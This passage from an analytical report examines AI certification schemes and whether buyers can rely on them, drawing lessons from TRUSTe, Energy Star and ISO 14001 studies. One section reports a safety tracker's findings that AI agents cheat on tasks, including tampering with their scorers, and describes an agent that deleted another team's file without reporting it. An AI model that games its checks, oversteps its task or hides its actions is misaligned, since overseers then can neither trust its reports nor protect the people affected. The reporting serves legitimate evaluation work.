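An applicant first answers questions that place it in a group, then assesses itself for free. It pays only when the D-Seal organisation begins its own checks. In 2021 the fee ranged from DKK 2,800 for companies with fewer than ten employees to DKK 52,250 for those with 250 to 999, and larger companies paid according to size. The fee also depended on risk. If the housing company had eight employees but its activities placed it in the third of the scheme's groups, it would have paid DKK 8,400 instead of DKK 2,800. That was still 60% below the group's normal fee,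 which kept the seal affordable for small firms doing sensitive work.

The low fees do not remove a conflict of interest that Cihon and colleagues pointed out while the seal was being prepared. One body, funded by applicants' fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits. It would lose income if it made the criteria too strict or failed too many companies, and no outside auditor could notice. The Swiss-based Digital Trust Label, a mark for digital services, has an expert group maintain the criteria and separate auditing companies examine the applicants, according to its *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024). The auditors may still want to please the companies they examine, but they cannot relax the criteria to do so.

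Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* reports that more than fifty companies were applying for the D-Seal at its launch. One of the first to receive it was Vissevasse, a small company that sells posters and notebooks online, according to DataEthics.eu's *Danish labeling program for digital accountability*. The seal's criteria include AI, so a small online poster shop was a rather modest test of it.

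The seal belongs to an independent private organisation and is supported by the Danish Business Authority. It was still in use in April 2026, when the security firm SecureFirst overstated its status in *What is the D-mark?* (2026) by describing it as Denmark's official certification scheme. A year earlier, one of the seal's backers, the business association Dansk Industri, was asking the government to give it the same official recognition as the Nordic Swan ecolabel. Dansk Industri also wanted regulators to accept the seal as evidence of compliance with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. One barrier to wider use, according to Dansk Industri's *Cyberpolitisk rapport 2025* (2025), is that many Danish companies sell in several countries and need a label that customers elsewhere in Europe know.

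### Private schemes, announced and in use

ForHumanity, an American non-profit, modelled its scheme on financial auditing. Volunteers help draft its audit criteria in public, and people who pass its courses and examinations can become certified auditors. An auditor may not examine a client that it has advised on how to pass. This rule separates the jobs that the D-Seal combines, though the company under audit still pays the auditor, as it does in financial auditing. If the housing company hired a consultant to fix its bias tests, a different firm would have to decide whether the fix was good enough.

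ForHumanity is better known for its criteria and training than for a list of certified AI systems. The number of trained auditors doesn't show how many systems have passed an audit.

The Responsible AI Institute, also an American non-profit, set out to certify individual AI systems. It worked on the plan with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. The draft criteria covered explainability, fairness, accountability, robustness, consumer protection and how an organisation operates the system. The institute meant to adapt them to particular uses such as lending and hiring, as Cihon and colleagues had recommended. The publicity covered a programme in development and its pilots, so it is not evidence that buyers could choose among certified products.

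Companies and research centres also offer their own marks. The Norwegian testing group Nemko has one for products that contain AI, such as appliances or machines. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* describes a review of governance and regulatory compliance, but this is the seller's own account of its service.

An Austrian research centre, Know Center (2026), awards a seal to AI tools, services, systems and models. Its seven criteria combine familiar subjects, such as data protection and human oversight, with economic viability, sustainability and "digital sovereignty". Fairness shares a criterion with transparency and explainability, so a council that cares about fairness would have to find out how much weight it had. Applicants also need an assessment from the research or prototype phase. Like Malta's sandbox, that can catch design faults early, but a prototype of the housing software would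 not yet have ranked any real housing applicants. Know Center says successful applicants receive a certificate and a web address with a seal number, which makes it harder for others to copy the logo and pass it off as their own.

### Reports and certificates for AI systems

German institutions have produced several methods for examining an AI system itself. In 2021 the Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services. The criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. AIC4 builds on the office's older criteria for ordinary cloud security, which a provider must also address. An independent auditor examines the service under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that Malta also used.

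The provider receives an auditor's report instead of a certificate. In a report that covers a period of operation, the auditor describes the tests and notes where a control failed. Suppose the housing software ran as a cloud service and its operator skipped two of twelve monthly bias checks. The auditor would note this in the report, whereas a certificate might show only a pass. The council would need someone who could read the report and judge whether the missed checks mattered.

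The Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation, published a broader assessment catalogue in the same year. It covers six subjects: fairness, human autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and safety, and privacy. For each one, the assessor first decides how much harm a failure could do. In the housing case, the need for protection would be high for fairness and privacy and much lower for physical safety. If the need is more than low, the developer sets measurable targets, documents what it has done to reach them and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

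The catalogue has no single pass mark for fairness because the right measure depends on the use, and the methods for meeting it depend on the technology. This avoids the rigid checklists that Cihon and colleagues warned about, but it leaves so much to the assessor's judgment that two careful assessors might accept different targets for the same software. Completing the catalogue produces a documented assessment but does not earn a certificate, though certifiers can use it as a basis for their own schemes.

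MISSION KI, a project with German government funding, developed a voluntary quality standard mainly for AI below the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Providers can assess themselves against it, so its basic product is also a documented result rather than a third-party certificate. The housing software would probably fall outside its main target group, since the Act treats many systems that decide access to public assistance as high-risk.

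In China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assesses AI models, development platforms and other products and issues certificates under the name "Trustworthy AI". Some assessments end in a grade, and Chinese companies often publicise the results. CAICT also helps to write the standards it assesses against. Critics of the D-Seal worried about much the same combination of roles, though CAICT has a ministry's backing. Its certificate is separate from the registration with the internet regulator that many public generative AI services in China need before launch. A company that advertises a high grade from CAICT has passed a technical assessment, but a buyer still has to find out which product CAICT examined and against which standard.

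## Can a buyer rely on these marks?

A council that has checked that a certificate covers the right product still has to decide whether to trust the certificate. AI certificates are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from older marks for websites, appliances and factories.

### Two marks that took applicants at their word

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others. He compared TRUSTe's membership list with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered,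 and scanned them for spyware.

By this measure, 50 of the 924 certified sites in the sample (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had reason to trust the site slightly less. Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it found that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Edelman suggests that such a seal can survive because its first members are reputable and users are slow to notice when the quality of members declines. None of the 28 members in January 1998 failed his test, while 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. He had to judge the early members by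 their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards distrust. The objection is partly fair, because TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could follow them all and still fail Edelman's test. Some of what he found was therefore not false certification but means-ends decoupling, where meeting the criteria doesn't achieve their purpose.

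According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Visitors had no way of knowing which seals were out of date. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and called the problems isolated. TRUSTe also said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

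Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, had government backing but a similar weakness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they applied to certify 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved another of the 15, a computer monitor, in less than 30 minutes. It rejected two products and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

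Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. It rejected two of those because it required verification by a specific firm it had chosen. In another case the investigators got round the requirement by declaring that their air cleaner met a safety standard. GAO tested only the application process, using products it had designed to meet the criteria on paper. The result shows that the programme did not check whether applicants were telling the truth, but it does not show how many real refrigerators with the label fell short.

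The ENERGY STAR programme changed quickly. Third-party certification became compulsory in January 2011, GAO found that year. The Environmental Protection Agency also had certifiers retest at least 10% of certified basic models, according to *ENERGY STAR® Testing and Verification*.

### Why outside audits may do better

ISO 14001 is a management system standard for environmental protection, structured much like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. An outside auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan for reducing harm. Researchers can compare certified factories with others because many countries collect emissions data.

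Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Companies that were already cleaner might be keener to apply, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Toffel, in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, examined thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that they improved further after adopting it.

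Zobel (2016), in *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, followed 66 certified and 50 uncertified Swedish firms over 12 years. After allowing for improvements the firms had made before certification, he found no significant difference in any of six environmental areas, though with so few firms he could have missed a modest effect. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) pooled 53 studies covering 182,926 companies. It found a positive effect overall for ISO 14001 and EMAS, a similar European scheme, and a stronger effect for firms that had held their certificates longer.

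*Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. It linked certifying all of a company's sites, rather than none, to about 16% less energy per unit of output, after allowing for the previous year's performance. It also found lower emissions per unit of energy and more use of renewables. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the estimates imply that full certification would eventually cut energy per unit of output by more than 99%.

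The same paper reviews sixteen earlier studies. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant effect and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed cases, certified South Korean plants polluted less but used energy less efficiently, because they ran more pollution-control equipment. Cihon and colleagues had warned that AI criteria could likewise improve one thing at the expense of another.

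On balance, ISO 14001 seems to do some good, though less reliably than its popularity suggests. Toffel credits independent verification, because earlier studies found much worse results in voluntary programmes without it. The two Energy Star rejections support this explanation. Weaker support comes from BBBOnLine, a rival web seal that examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. Only three of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, but the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. In his table's estimate for complex sites, the certified ones were less trustworthy than the others.

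Another possible explanation is that the ISO 14001 studies measured whether companies improved on average, whereas GAO tested whether a cheat could get certified. Companies with a mark can improve on average even if the scheme fails to keep cheats out. A council buying housing software should care about both, and it has less evidence than the environmental researchers had, because no public register records how often such software treats disabled applicants unfairly.

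### Who should pay the certifier?

Most certifiers, like the body behind the Danish D-Seal, depend on fees from the companies they examine, and they rarely suffer when a certified product turns out to be bad. Edelman saw this as one reason for TRUSTe's low standards and suggested making certifiers liable for negligence.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that buyers would know less if they paid for certification instead of sellers. These invented numbers illustrate their model. Of 100 housing software suppliers, 40 sell good systems, which cost 60 to make and are worth 100 to a council. The other 60 sell bad systems, which cost nothing to make and are worth 20. Each supplier knows which kind it has.

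If suppliers pay for certification, a good supplier will pay up to 40 for a certificate that lets it charge 100. Bad suppliers don't apply because they would fail. Councils therefore know that a system without a certificate is bad and pay 20 for it, so every system sells at a fair price.

If councils pay for inspections instead, they can't infer anything from a missing certificate, because it only means that no council has ordered an inspection. The 40 good suppliers charge a price of 60, and 40 of the 60 bad suppliers bluff by charging the same, so half the systems at that price are bad. Councils inspect two thirds of them. A bluff then succeeds one time in three and earns 20 on average, the same as a bad supplier would earn by being honest. About 13 councils pay 60 for a bad system, and about 27 sales fall through after an inspection.

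The certifier profits from this confusion. Councils will pay most for an inspection when they are least sure what they are buying, so the certifier charges 20 per inspection, the price at which half the expensive systems are bad.

The model assumes that the certifier is honest and charges more than its costs. If a government subsidised inspections heavily enough, buyer-paid certification could be the better arrangement. Stahl and Strausz leave out corruption, arguing that a bad supplier would want to bribe the certifier whoever paid the fee. Their point about bribes is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about TRUSTe, which had a reason to be lenient even without a bribe.

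They also cite the car industry, where the supplier of a part requests the testing in about 80% of cases. A faulty part eventually fails, which exposes a careless certifier, but bias in housing software may never be noticed. Another example is the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest, which used to order test products directly from manufacturers but now buys them in shops because it found that manufacturers had manipulated them. An AI assessor could likewise test the version that customers use instead of a copy prepared for the audit.

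A second model is less favourable to certifiers. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, assume that a seller does not know the quality of its product until a certifier tests it. The seller can hide a bad result, and buyers cannot tell whether an uncertified product failed the test or never took it. A single certifier bears the cost of testing, and better products are worth more to sellers as well as buyers.

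If every seller took the test, buyers would assume the worst about any product without a certificate, and hiding a bad result would be pointless. The certifier earns more by setting its fee so that only some sellers take the test. Buyers then pay a reasonable price for uncertified products, and a seller with a bad result can pass as untested. Sellers will pay more for a test that gives them this option, but buyers learn only part of what the certifier knows.

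Suppose instead that a regulator chooses the test and the certifier only sets the fee and sells it. A regulator who wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and disclose the result. When the roles are divided this way, this is an argument against fine grades such as the A to G label proposed in Germany. But more information is not necessarily better in this model, because every product sells anyway and testing only adds costs.

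Both models partly apply to the housing company. It knows how thoroughly it tested its software, as the sellers in Stahl and Strausz's model know their quality, but it may not know whether the software is biased, which is closer to Asseyer and Weksler's assumption. A public list of all applicants would help with the bias problem, because a company that failed a test could no longer pretend it had never been tested. In a market with few applicants, such as Malta's, a council can learn very little from the lack of a mark in any case.

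### What a company's certificate can hide

Critics accuse some AI companies of "ethics washing", or announcing ethical principles to improve their reputation without acting on them. Cihon and colleagues see accurate certification as a remedy because an assessor can check whether a company keeps its promises. A weak certificate can make the problem worse by making those promises look official. For example, according to Edelman, TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, regardless of its content.

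Even a demanding certificate for a company may leave out what a buyer most needs to know. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the system that scores them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. In one run, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

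Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system behind products such as the Gemini app. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may cheat, so both results are compatible with an accurate certificate. A council buying an assistant built on Gemini would have to ask its supplier which model the assistant uses.

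Comparing companies leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI, whose pages list no such certificate, had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for two models from Anthropic, which is certified. A handful of companies is too few to show whether certification affects cheating. The rates also don't predict how often a model would cheat in a council office, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to look for cheating.

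The tracker avoids one weakness of certification, which is that a developer can hide a bad result. Gray Swan tests new models whether or not their makers want it to, and it publishes every result. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the questions are fair.

### Do labels help people trust the right systems?

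Studies of whether labels increase trust in AI have produced conflicting results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which labels increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. The first appears to be by a Swiss team led by Nicolas Scharowski, which interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Participants were more willing to trust and use AI with a label, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski's team found in an online experiment that a seal generally made no difference, although people who trusted the organisation behind it did trust the AI more.

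Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that labels matter most for systems people find moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems they already strongly trust or distrust. That could explain some of the disagreement, as could the certifier's reputation.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels graded properties such as energy use and accuracy. Participants found the labels easier to understand than technical reports, and several said they would help with decisions. They disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. The sample was small, and five of the participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. The study recorded participants' opinions of the labels but did not test whether the labels helped them choose better systems.

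More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Two of GAO's fake manufacturers received enquiries from real companies that had found them on Energy Star's list of partners and wanted to buy their products. Most label experiments measure whether a label makes buyers more confident, and by that standard the Energy Star label had worked.

A better experiment would give people both reliable and unreliable systems, with a label that was usually but not always accurate. Researchers could then count how often people chose a reliable system with and without the label, and how often they noticed when the label was wrong. For the housing software, the most useful measure would be whether caseworkers using a certified system still corrected its mistakes.

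### What marks add when the law requires checks

The British government has considered whether it is too early to certify AI. In 2021 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting on them. It judged the field too young to settle on one way of certifying or accrediting the people who do this work. In a second roadmap, published in 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favoured starting with the professionals. Certifying their methods or accrediting their firms would require agreed technical standards, many of which were still missing. The department planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need.

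Cihon and colleagues rated certificates for individuals lowest, but they were thinking mainly of people who build or manage AI, whose certificates give little information about their products. A qualified assessor at least examines the product. Her knowledge will go out of date just as quickly, though, so a certificate for assessors would need regular renewal.

Legal duties will soon overlap with voluntary marks. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public assistance, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. For most of the uses covered from 2027, probably including the housing software, providers may assess their own compliance, which is self-certification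 in Cihon and colleagues' terms, but with legal penalties.

A voluntary mark could therefore add an outside examination that the law does not require, set a higher standard than the law, or give grades where the law only sets a minimum. A mark that repeats the law adds little. The first rule on TRUSTe's list, for example, was that sites must let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required. A certificate also does not prove legal compliance. Under the AI Act, only standards that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose create a presumption of compliance, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for that purpose.

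Illinois goes further for a much smaller group, requiring the largest developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Company-wide voluntary certificates may add less once those audits begin, but the audits will not cover the housing company, which is far too small. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the conflict of interest will remain, although developers will no longer be able to avoid an unfavourable audit by not applying for one.

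Until December 2027, a European council that wants the Act's checks on its housing software can write them into the contract. It can also ask for the assessor's full report and the right to have someone else repeat the bias tests.
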